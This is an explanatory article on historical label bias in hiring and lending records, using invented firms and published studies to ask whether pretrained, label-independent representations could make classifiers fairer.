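# Historical label bias in hiring and lending data, and whether representations learned without labels reduce it

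## How a classifier learns from past decisions

Lenders and employers use classifiers, machine-learning models that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier learns its sorting rule from examples, which in hiring and lending are often decisions that people made earlier. If those people treated one group worse than another, their discrimination distorts the examples, and this distortion is called historical label bias.

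One proposed remedy is to train the model first to describe applicants from data that contain no decisions, and only then to predict the decisions. Whether this helps depends on how a classifier works, which this section explains using two invented firms. Alder Bank makes personal loans, and Brook Logistics hires warehouse supervisors.

### Features, labels and proxies

Alder keeps a table with one row for each past applicant. Most columns hold features, the facts a model may use: income, years in the current job, postcode, and payments in and out of an account. One column holds the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. At Alder, the label is the loan officer's decision, "approved" or "refused". Brook has the same kind of table, with CV text as the features and "hired" or "not hired" as the label.

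Every applicant also has a sensitive attribute, a group membership such as race, sex or age that the decision should not depend on. Deleting the column that records this attribute usually does little to remove its influence, because other columns, called proxy features, help to predict it. Examples are a postcode in a segregated city and a women's football team listed on a CV. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed deletion as ineffective for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

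Many features that are each weakly correlated with group membership can together predict it accurately. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature barely helps in guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history can contain hundreds. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each feature, and the features are independent and normally distributed. The best guess of a person's group is then right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with 100 and about 98% with 400.

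### What the label stands for

Alder wants to know who will repay, rather than whom its loan officers would have approved, and Brook wants to know who can run a warehouse shift. These are the intended labels, and the decisions in the two tables are the recorded labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and Coston, 2023) points out that people reason about things they cannot observe directly, such as future job performance, while predictive models are trained to predict whatever proxy an existing dataset contains.

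In hiring data, the label that stands in for job performance is usually someone's decision. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at the recruitment-software company Eightfold tested their own model and its rivals against a "ground-truth" label. That label counts a candidate as successful after, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, none of which measures job performance. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes earlier matching systems that learned from recruiters' past actions and the outcomes of applications.

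Lending records can provide a label closer to the intended one. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the financial-technology company Revolut trained a credit-scoring model to predict default within the first 12 months. But a lender learns who defaults only among the people it lent to, a problem known as selective labels.

A Massachusetts case involved both a proxy feature and a model built on past decisions. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, scored refinancing applicants partly by the average default rate at their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until 2018, underwriters could also override the scores at their discretion. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest then designed its model for new student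 loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate the refinancing decisions. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the settlement to July 2025.

### What training does

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. Suppose 100 past applicants at Alder had identical features, and the loan officers approved 60 of them. Because their features are identical, the model gives all 100 the same score, *s*. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the total squared error, a common measure of misfit, is 60(1 − *s*)² + 40*s*². This is smallest at *s* = 0.6, the share that the officers approved.

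Suppose 80 of the 100 would have repaid. A score of 0.8 would match the repayment rate, which is what the bank wants to predict, but it raises the total error from 24 to 28, so training moves the score back towards 0.6. Ten times as many records with the same approval rate would only hold the score more firmly at 0.6.

The score that minimises squared error for someone with features *x* is *r*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], the average label *Y* among people who share those features. *Classification* compares this to a "statistical lookup table". A lender turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold, which is one half if both kinds of mistake cost the same. *Y* is whatever the label column contains, so it measures repayment only if somebody recorded repayment.

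The number of possible combinations of feature values grows exponentially with the number of features, so in real data Alder will rarely have seen an earlier applicant who matches a new one exactly. The model has to base its prediction on past decisions about similar applicants, and which applicants count as similar depends on how the model represents them.

### Encoder and prediction head

A modern classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an applicant's raw data into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the prediction head turns that list into a score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as *f*(*x*) = *v* · *g*(*x*), where *x* is the raw data, *g* is the encoder and *v* is the head, a set of weights. The score is the sum of the numbers in the representation, each multiplied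 by its weight.

Alder can train the encoder and the head together on the recorded labels. The encoder then learns to keep whatever helps predict the officers' verdicts. Alternatively, Alder can pretrain the encoder on data without labels and attach a head later. Pretraining then requires a different task, one that can be built from the data alone.

*Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) defines an autoencoder as an encoder that maps the input to a compressed code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. Both are trained to make the reconstruction match the input as closely as possible. *CARTA* (2026) applies a version of this to card payments, compressing each into 16 numbers and discarding the decoder after training. Fraud labels were available, but its designers withheld them from the encoder. Revolut trained its encoder on a related task, filling in hidden parts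 of customers' account histories across 26 million records.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two versions of the same item similar representations and different items dissimilar ones. For a photograph, the two versions can be two crops. A row in a table has no obvious equivalent, so *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) makes a new version by corrupting a random subset of the row's features. Payment histories have an order, which *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026) uses by training its encoder to tell the true continuation of a history from other sequences in the same batch of data.

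A general text embedding is a ready-made representation of a passage of text. Brook could buy an encoder that produces these embeddings and run its CVs through it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*. A pretrained language model processes the text, and a pooling step combines its word-by-word output into one fixed-length list of numbers. Contrastive training then adjusts the model so that matching texts, such as a question and its answer or the title and body of a web page, get similar embeddings.

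Some of those matching pairs come from labelled data, since two texts in the same category can count as a match. But the categories are things like the sentiment of a product review, and none of them come from Brook's hiring decisions. For Brook, the embedding is therefore a label-independent representation, one that an encoder learned without using the recorded labels.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

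Even with a pretrained encoder, Alder still needs a head, which has to learn from the recorded labels. Alder can choose whether the encoder learns from them too. If it freezes the encoder, only the head changes. If it fine-tunes, it continues training some or all of the encoder on the labels, so the encoder is no longer independent of them. Kumar and colleagues give the formula for each fine-tuning adjustment in a simple linear model, and the labels appear in it directly.

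Fine-tuning can change an encoder's pretrained features enough to affect accuracy. Across ten image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate than using a frozen encoder on familiar data, but about 7 points less accurate on data of a different kind. They attribute the lower accuracy to distortion of the pretrained features. When they trained the head first and fine-tuned afterwards, the features changed 10 to 100 times less.

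*CARTA* and *Temporal Contrastive Transformer* both keep the encoder frozen, but lenders have a commercial reason to fine-tune it. Ostroukhov and colleagues compared a frozen encoder carrying a simple linear head with light fine-tuning, which updated 2–4% of the model's weights. On credit scoring, fine-tuning improved a measure of how well the score identifies the rare defaulters by 10–20%, depending on model size. The labels in that test recorded whether borrowers defaulted. If the labels were loan officers' decisions instead, fine-tuning would fit the encoder to those decisions.

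### Two measures of fairness

de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, in *Fairness in machine learning*, list 19 definitions of a fair classifier. Two of them come up constantly in work on biased labels. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal rates among the qualified members of each group: of the people who would repay a loan, the same share should get one, whichever group they belong to.

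Suppose Brook tests a new shortlisting model on 200 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Because Brook is invented, the table can show how many applicants could actually do the job, a figure no real employer has. Everyone the managers hired could do the job, and the model shortlists only people the managers hired.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
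| Able to do the job (intended label) | 50 | 50 |
| Hired by past managers (recorded label) | 50 | 25 |
| Shortlisted by the model | 40 | 20 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of all applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those hired | 80% | 80% |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those able | 80% | 40% |

Brook can check demographic parity without any label, and the model fails because it selects 40% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B. Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified, and Brook has only the managers' decisions to determine that. Among the applicants the managers approved, the model selects 80% in both groups, so it appears fair. Among the applicants who could do the job, it selects 80% from group A and 40% from group B. The managers rejected 25 able applicants from group B, and a test against the recorded label leaves all 25 out. *The Fragility of Fairness*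 (2024) warns that a model can appear to meet a fairness standard because the standard has inherited the bias of the recorded outcome.

Demographic parity needs no label, but Hardt and colleagues had two objections to it. A firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in the true outcome. The second objection does not apply if the groups do not differ. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) assume that potential for university study has the same distribution in every group, so admitting students by potential alone produces demographic parity. They accept that this may not hold for every label. The assumption is harder to defend for loan repayment, which depends on income and savings as well as on character.

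### The question

The head always learns from the recorded labels, but the encoder can be pretrained without them. It is an open question whether doing so would give an employer or lender with biased records fairer decisions, judged by the intended label. Label independence is easily confused with group independence. A representation is label-independent if it does not depend on past decisions. It is group-independent if nobody can use it to predict the sensitive attribute better than they could by knowing how common each group is. A representation can have either property without the other. For example, one learned without past decisions may still reveal an applicant's group, because the encoder's inputs include the applicant's postcode and payments.

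## What label bias is, and what it is not

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded and intended labels that differs between groups. At Brook, half of group B's able applicants have the wrong label, and none of group A's do. Several other data faults can look much the same in a table of past decisions, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Telling them apart requires a definition precise enough to use in calculations.

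### Labels that flip

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world in which everyone has the correct label, and a biased process that turns this world into the data a firm holds. The process flips some labels, from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse, but does not change people's features. The chance of a flip depends only on a person's group and correct label. Two qualified applicants from the same group are therefore equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever their CVs contain.

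Take all the people in one group who share the same features. Let *p* be the share whose intended label is favourable. Let *d* be the chance that the process flips a favourable label down, and *u* the chance that it flips an unfavourable label up. The share with a favourable recorded label is then

*q* = (1 − *d*)*p* + *u*(1 − *p*) = *u* + (1 − *d* − *u*)*p*.

This is a straight line in *p*, and each group has its own line because each has its own *d* and *u*.

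Suppose Alder's officers refuse 30% of the group B applicants who would repay and approve 10% of those who would not. Group B's approval rate is then *q* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the share of applicants who would repay. Where 80% would repay, the officers approve 58%, and where 20% would repay, they approve 22%. The approval rates still rank applicants correctly within group B, but not across the two groups. If the officers make no mistakes in group A, applicants there with a 50% chance of repaying have a 50% approval rate, while group B applicants with a 60% chance have only a 46% approval rate. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting scores distorted in this way amounts to using a different threshold for each group.

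Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study two one-sided versions of label bias. In one, past decision-makers recognised only some of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group, as happened at Brook. In the other, they labelled some unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified, so label bias can exist even if nobody was wrongly refused.

Favier and colleagues assume that flips do not depend on the features, a simplification that makes the mathematics possible. But a prejudiced loan officer may well approve a group B applicant with a high salary and no debts, and discriminate only in borderline cases. Then *d* varies with the features, and the relation is no longer a straight line.

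### A looser definition

Rateike and colleagues say that data have label bias whenever the recorded label depends statistically on the sensitive attribute, a definition that does not involve flipped labels. They assume that groups do not differ in the intended label, so any difference in the recorded label must come from the recording process. The definition is easy to apply because it only requires comparing the groups' average recorded labels.

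The two definitions give different results when the groups differ in the intended label. The table shows two invented banks whose officers classified past applicants as good or bad risks, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Bank 1, group A | Bank 1, group B | Bank 2, group A | Bank 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Would repay, but classed as a bad risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
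| Classed as a good risk | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At Bank 1 every label is correct, so there is no label bias in Favier and colleagues' sense, but the recorded rates differ, so the data meet the looser definition of label bias. At Bank 2 the officers misjudged a quarter of the group B applicants who would repay, but the recorded rates are still equal, so the data don't meet the looser definition. Rateike and colleagues' definition is reliable only when their assumption holds, and it is false at both banks.

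The flipping definition gives the right answer in both cases, but using it requires knowing who would repay. A real bank does not know this about the people it refused. Anyone who applies it to real records therefore has to assume something about what a fair world would look like.

### Two assumptions about a fair world

Favier and colleagues consider two assumptions about the intended label. The first, equal rates overall, is that the intended label is independent of group. Men and women may differ in their features, but the same share of each would repay. The second, equal rates given the features, is that two people with the same features have the same chance of repaying, regardless of group. Under the second assumption the groups can differ overall, for example because fewer applicants in one group have a long job history.

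Favier and colleagues call the second assumption "We're All Equal". The name can confuse readers, because Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses it for the view that groups have equal underlying abilities, which is closer to the first assumption.

If groups have equal repayment rates overall, demographic parity is a sensible target. If the rates are equal only among applicants with the same features, the lender should treat similar applicants alike and accept any remaining gap in approval rates. In that case, group membership does not help predict repayment once the features are known, which strengthens the case for leaving it out of the model, although proxy features may still reveal it.

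Favier and colleagues show that data can contradict either assumption, using two small invented datasets of men and women who hold different degrees. The table gives the share of each group with a favourable recorded label.

| Degree | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
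| Doctorate | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| All | 71% | 27% | 56% | 44% |

In dataset 1, women at every degree level received favourable labels at two-thirds the rate of men. This is consistent with women having been as likely to be qualified as men with the same degree, and a biased process having flipped a third of the women's favourable labels.

In dataset 1, men and women cannot have the same true rate of favourable labels overall. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so the process flipped no men's labels in either direction, and the men's true rate is the recorded 71%. No woman with only a bachelor's degree has a favourable label, so the process flipped no women's labels to favourable. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a favourable label, so it flipped at most a third of women's favourable labels to unfavourable. The women's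 true rate is therefore at most their recorded 27% divided by two-thirds, or about 41%, well below the men's 71%.

Dataset 2 gives the opposite result. Men and women have the same rates at the bachelor's and doctoral levels but not at the master's level. A process that ignores features could not have lowered the women's rate only at the master's level, so the true rates cannot be equal given the features. They could still be equal overall, at any value between one-third and two-thirds.

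That wide range is typical, because records can rule out an assumption but rarely determine how much bias there was. A recorded rate of 40% could come from a true rate of 80% with half the favourable labels flipped, or from a true rate of 50% with a fifth of them flipped. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) note that learning the flip rates and the classifier together has no unique best solution. They take the flip rates from background knowledge, or estimate them from a small sample that has both true and recorded labels. Favier and colleagues accept that their tests also face a serious obstacle in practice, because they need the exact recorded rate for every combination of features.

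### Other faults in the data

Random label noise consists of mistakes that have nothing to do with group, such as a clerk at Alder ticking the wrong box. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) draws the line there: noise is independent of the sensitive attribute, while bias depends on it and runs in one direction. (Favier and colleagues also allow bias in both directions.)

Adriaensen and colleagues combine noise and bias in one loan example. Officers refuse 21% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and random mistakes then reverse some decisions in every neighbourhood. If mistakes reverse 5% of decisions, applicants with an 80% chance of repaying have a recorded approval rate of 77% in other neighbourhoods and 62% in the poor one. Noise accounts for the drop from 80% to 77%, and bias for nearly all of the further drop to 62%.

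With selective labels, the outcomes of refused applicants are missing rather than wrong. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* against assuming that all refused applicants would have defaulted, which turns missing labels into biased ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in each group would repay, and Alder lends to 60 of every 100 in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B, without regard to who would repay. Among borrowers, 80% repay in both groups. If Alder records everyone it refused as a defaulter, the recorded repayment rates become 48% for group A and 32% for group B.

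Under-representation means too few records from one group, even if every label is right. Brook might have files on 900 men and 30 women, too few women to learn what a good female applicant looks like. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared under-representation with label bias on seven datasets, including German credit records. They either deleted records of the disadvantaged group from the training data, in some runs all of them, or changed that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Under-representation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, and label bias combined with proxy features could do far more harm.

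Missing records can also distort rates when their absence depends on the outcome. Favier and colleagues call this selection bias and show that it multiplies the odds of a favourable label, whereas label bias changes the probability linearly. Suppose 80% of borrowers in group B repaid, so the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. If Alder loses the files of half of those who repaid, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the recorded repayment rate falls to 67%. If it keeps every file but wrongly marks half of those who repaid as defaulters, the recorded rate falls to 40%.

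When the error is in the features, the label is correct but the data describe the person inaccurately. For example, Adriaensen and colleagues describe an employer or lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. Correct labels make this kind of error easier to fix. Baumann simulated college admissions in which test scores understated one group's ability, and a model given each applicant's group learned to correct for the error with only a slight loss of accuracy. Removing group membership from the model made it unfair and less accurate.

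Omitted features are relevant facts that the firm never collected. If Alder does not record savings, its model may rely on postcode instead, and postcode may depend on group. Baumann writes that leaving out a relevant feature does not generally create a disparity by itself, but can make an existing one worse.

Adding an omitted feature can make a model worse when the labels are biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a model should exclude a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, Brook's managers might have disliked career breaks even though applicants who had taken one performed slightly better than others with similar CVs. Adding career breaks to the model would then make it better at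 predicting the managers' decisions but worse at predicting performance.

### Real differences and the lending simulation

Label bias is most easily confused with a real difference between groups caused by earlier injustice. Discrimination at work can leave one group with lower incomes, and lower incomes can lead to more defaults. These defaults are real, and the bank records them accurately. Baumann calls this historical bias, and uses "measurement bias on the label" for label bias, where the recorded outcome is wrong.

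Baumann and four researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo built a simulation to compare the two. Each simulated applicant belongs to a group and has financial resources, other characteristics and an underlying score that determines whether they repay. In the historical version, belonging to the disadvantaged group, here women, lowers the score itself, so women repay less often. In the measurement version, group has no effect on repayment, but the bank's records understate women's scores. This version draws on an example in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019), in which bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so men are more likely to be recorded as having repaid.

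The researchers trained a model on the recorded labels in each version and compared its predictions with actual repayment. They also tried several ways to make its decisions fairer.

| | Historical bias | Measurement bias on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Do women repay less often? | Yes | No |
| Do the records show women repaying less often? | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of enforcing demographic parity | Equal approval rates, at a growing cost in accuracy | Removes the effect of the bias |
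| Effect of enforcing equal opportunity on the recorded labels | Works as intended | Fails when judged by actual repayment |
| Effect of removing the sensitive attribute | Equal approval rates | Removes the effect of the bias |

In the measurement version, the model's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the bias, because the model underestimated how many women would repay. Only the two corrections that don't use the labels to decide what is fair worked.

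They succeeded partly because of how the simulation was designed. No other feature in these two versions revealed an applicant's sex, so deleting the sex column removed all information about it. In a bank's data, postcodes and payment histories would still carry some of that information. The bias also lowered every woman's recorded score by the same amount on average. Baumann warns that demographic parity would work less well if the bias also depended on other characteristics.

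More generally, the two causes leave very similar patterns in the data but call for different responses. Demographic parity made decisions less accurate in one version and corrected them in the other. A bank cannot tell from its own records alone which version matches its situation. It would have to find out how its clerks treated late payments.

### Hard cases

Binns argues that apparent conflicts between measures of fairness often come from unstated assumptions about the purpose of a decision and the source of the unfairness. Disputes over whether a label is biased often come from the same kinds of assumptions. In the following three cases, whether the label is biased depends largely on what the decision-maker means to predict.

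The first is a loan that defaulted because its interest rate was discriminatory. Suppose Alder charged 100 group B borrowers 14% interest and equally risky group A borrowers the standard 9%. Of the 100, 75 repaid, but 85 would have repaid at 9%. If the intended label is repayment on the loan's actual terms, all 25 defaults are labelled correctly. If it is repayment on standard terms, ten of the 25 are wrong, so discrimination has flipped ten of the 85 labels that should be favourable, or about 12%. A bank that now plans to offer everyone the standard rate needs the label for repayment on standard terms.

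Lenient deadlines are a simpler case, because a man and a woman can pay on the same day and get different labels. The higher interest rate, by contrast, changed what borrowers did, and it changed the outcome only for those with little money to spare. The chance of a flipped label therefore depended on income as well as group, so the straight-line formula does not describe this case.

A performance review by a biased manager is usually a case of label bias. If Brook's manager takes half a point off the rating of everyone in group B, the ratings no longer measure performance equally well in both groups. Suppose Brook counts 3 out of 5 as satisfactory. A group B employee who deserves 4.5 still passes, while one who deserves 3.2 fails, so the bias flips labels only for employees who deserve a rating just above the pass mark. This is label bias in the general sense, but without the uniform flip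 rate that Favier and colleagues assume.

The manager might instead give group B the worst shifts and no training, and then rate the resulting performance accurately. The ratings would be biased only as a measure of how well the employees would perform under a fair manager, which is what Brook needs to know if it is about to replace the current manager.

Unequal schooling produces a gap in skills before anyone applies for a job. Baumann describes a view on which two groups that start with equal potential can acquire different skills, and their CVs can report those skills accurately. Rateike and colleagues take potential as the intended label for university admission, so under their definition grades that reflect such a gap are biased. If Brook needs someone to run a warehouse shift next Monday, the intended label is present skill, and an accurate record of that skill contains no label bias,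 however unjust the schools were. If Brook is choosing people for a two-year training scheme, the intended label is the ability to learn the job, and the same record understates that ability in the group with the worse schools.

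## The evidence that hiring and lending records are biased

A firm's own records rarely show how many of its labels are wrong, so researchers who study hiring use fictitious applicants. Those who study lending mostly have to use real applications, and their results are more open to dispute.

### How a correspondence experiment works

In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious applications and count the replies. They write CVs of similar quality and randomly assign each one a name that most readers associate with a particular race or sex. With enough applications, the CVs under Black-sounding names are as good on average as those under white-sounding names, so if employers call one group less often, they are reacting to the names.

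Hiring records don't support that inference, because a gap between two groups of real applicants could come from differences in experience, or in something the interviewer noticed and never wrote down. The experiment also makes the two groups equally qualified, at least on paper, which Favier and colleagues could only assume. If the employer means to judge applicants on what their CVs contain, a gap in callbacks directly measures label bias.

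The best-known CV experiment on racial bias in hiring is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 CVs in response to 1,300 advertisements in the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* between July 2001 and May 2002. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If employers judged the white-named applicants correctly, they wrongly rejected a third of the Black-named applicants who should have been called back, and a dataset of their decisions would label those applicants unfavourably.

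A stronger CV also raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. The straight-line formula for flipped labels predicts this. If employers discard a fixed share of one group's favourable labels, that group's gain from an extra qualification shrinks by the same share.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from names, though a name such as Lakisha may suggest a poor family as well as a race.

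### Differences between employers

An average gap could mean that most employers discriminate a little or that a few discriminate a lot. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a much larger experiment to find out which. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, choosing up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. In all, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs and recorded whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days.

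Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other details on the applications, the estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points. Contact rates did not differ detectably among first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that employers were responding to race rather than to the associations of particular names.

The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. They could not rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly.

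The average is even less informative for sex. The companies contacted men and women equally often overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US experiments and also found no significant overall gap. An individual employer's records may still be biased, and a model trained on them will learn from that employer's own recruiters. A software vendor that pools records from many employers may see equal hiring rates for men and women even though most of those employers were biased.

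Kline and colleagues compare their result with two other US experiments, by Nunley and colleagues (2015) and by Agan and Starr (2018). The gaps are similar in percentage points but differ in proportion, because the large companies contacted far more of their applicants. The table's last column converts each proportional gap into a share of flipped labels, assuming employers labelled the white applicants correctly.

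| Experiment | Gap in percentage points | Extra callbacks for white names | Black applicants' favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | About 3 | 50% | 33% |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 | 23% | 19% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2.6 | 17% | 15% |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.1 | 9% | 8% |

Employers may instead have called back too many white applicants, in which case the wrong labels are among the favourable ones for white applicants. The experiments measure only the difference in treatment, so they cannot show which group was treated correctly.

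### Pooled results

A 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues, which Kline and colleagues cite, found that white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants in recent US experiments. A newer meta-analysis, *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), compares hiring with rental housing. For race and ethnicity, it draws on 1,670 estimates from 223 studies in 33 countries. The gap in positive responses was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting, with a 95% interval from 6% to 25%. A second method, which corrects for the tendency of small studies to be published only when their results are striking, gave a difference of 7%.

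In *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, Lippens (2025) analysed 283 studies of hiring, representing about 1.4 million applications. Before correction, applicants with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds received 41% fewer positive responses than majority applicants. Correcting for publication bias reduced many of the estimates. With further adjustments for study design, the gap for Asian applicants fell to 7%, and its interval included zero. In field data that Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) reuse in *The Illusion of Fairness*, callbacks also differed by age, and were 18% lower for middle-aged applicants and 35% lower for older applicants than for young ones.

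The size of the bias can also depend on when an employer made its decisions. Lippens found that in Western Europe, the ratio of minority to majority response rates fell by about 7% for each percentage point of unemployment above the level at which jobseekers and vacancies balance. Race discrimination in North America showed no such pattern. A Western European firm's hiring records from a recession may therefore contain more label bias than its records from a boom.

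### From callback to job offer

Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so a correspondence experiment ends before the employer decides whom to hire. Kline and colleagues warn that such experiments may miss bias that appears only at later stages, or among applicants with qualifications outside the range the researchers chose.

Some older experiments sent trained testers to apply in person, so researchers could track job offers as well as callbacks. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020) pooled these in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback*. Majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants. Among applicants who got a callback, those from the majority were about 1.6 times as likely to get an offer. Discrimination at the two stages was only weakly correlated,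 so an employer that invites both groups equally may still favour one of them after the interview.

The callback gap may therefore understate the bias in "hired" and "not hired" labels used to train a model. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well, because the applicants were fictitious and had no job performance to measure.

### Mortgage approvals

A lender's records can contain two labels, approval and repayment. Approval is a decision, like a callback.

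The largest body of evidence on loan approvals concerns US mortgages, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report their applications, including the applicant's race. For decades the public data lacked credit histories, so a racial gap in denial rates could reflect debts or missed payments that underwriters could see but researchers couldn't.

Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, asked lenders for missing information on applications from 1990, including applicants' credit history and debts. The lenders had denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. When the researchers controlled for the details in the files, the 18-point gap shrank to about 8 points. On those figures, equal treatment would have raised the approval rate for minority applicants from 72% to about 80%, so about a tenth of the minority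 applicants who would have been approved were instead labelled as denied.

Critics argued that the data contained errors and still left out factors that underwriters considered. Ross and Yinger examined these objections at length in *The Color of Credit* (2002) and concluded that they did not account for the gap.

More recent studies disagree about how much of the gap remains. Martinez and Kirchner (2021) analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019 for *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, an investigation for the news organisation The Markup. After controlling for 17 factors, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than similar white applicants. Industry groups objected that the public data omitted credit scores.

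Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) had confidential data that included those scores, as well as the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which assess applications without using the applicant's race. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, they report that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. They used the automated recommendations to show that at least part of this remaining gap comes from risk factors that lenders saw but the data did not include.

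This is the strongest recent evidence because its controls come closest to what the underwriter saw. It suggests much less unequal treatment than the Boston study found. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, a 2-point gap means that it changed about 2% of favourable labels to unfavourable ones, well below the shares in the hiring experiments. But the estimate excludes anyone whom a loan officer discouraged from completing an application. It also controls for credit scores, which hides part of the bias if the scores understate how reliably one group repays.

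### Repayment as a label

Repayment labels depend less on a loan officer's opinion, because they record whether the borrower made the payments. An officer who dislikes a group can refuse its members loans, but that dislike alone can't make a borrower default. Discriminatory interest rates and unequal leniency over deadlines can still distort the labels, as in the earlier examples. Selective labels are a more pervasive problem, because repayment is recorded only for people the lender approved.

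Suppose Alder's officers approve group A applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying, but require at least an 85% chance from group B. Each group has 100 borrowers, at the following levels of risk.

| Chance of repaying | Group A borrowers | Group B borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 20 |
| 85% | 0 | 80 |
| 80% | 20 | 0 |
| Expected to repay | 92 | 87 |

The officers held group B to a stricter standard, but group B still had more defaults in total. Someone comparing the totals might conclude that the officers had been lenient towards group B, even though every repayment label here is correct. The comparison is misleading because it averages over all borrowers, while the discrimination affected only applicants near the cut-off.

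Alder's records contain no group B borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, so a model trained on these records must estimate those borrowers' risk from group A or from safer borrowers in group B. If features relate to repayment differently in the two groups, that estimate may be wrong, and more records of the same kind won't correct it.

### Systems trained on past decisions

Few public cases show how an organisation turned discretionary decisions into training data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school whose admissions software reproduced its selectors' bias. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool that had learned to mark down women.

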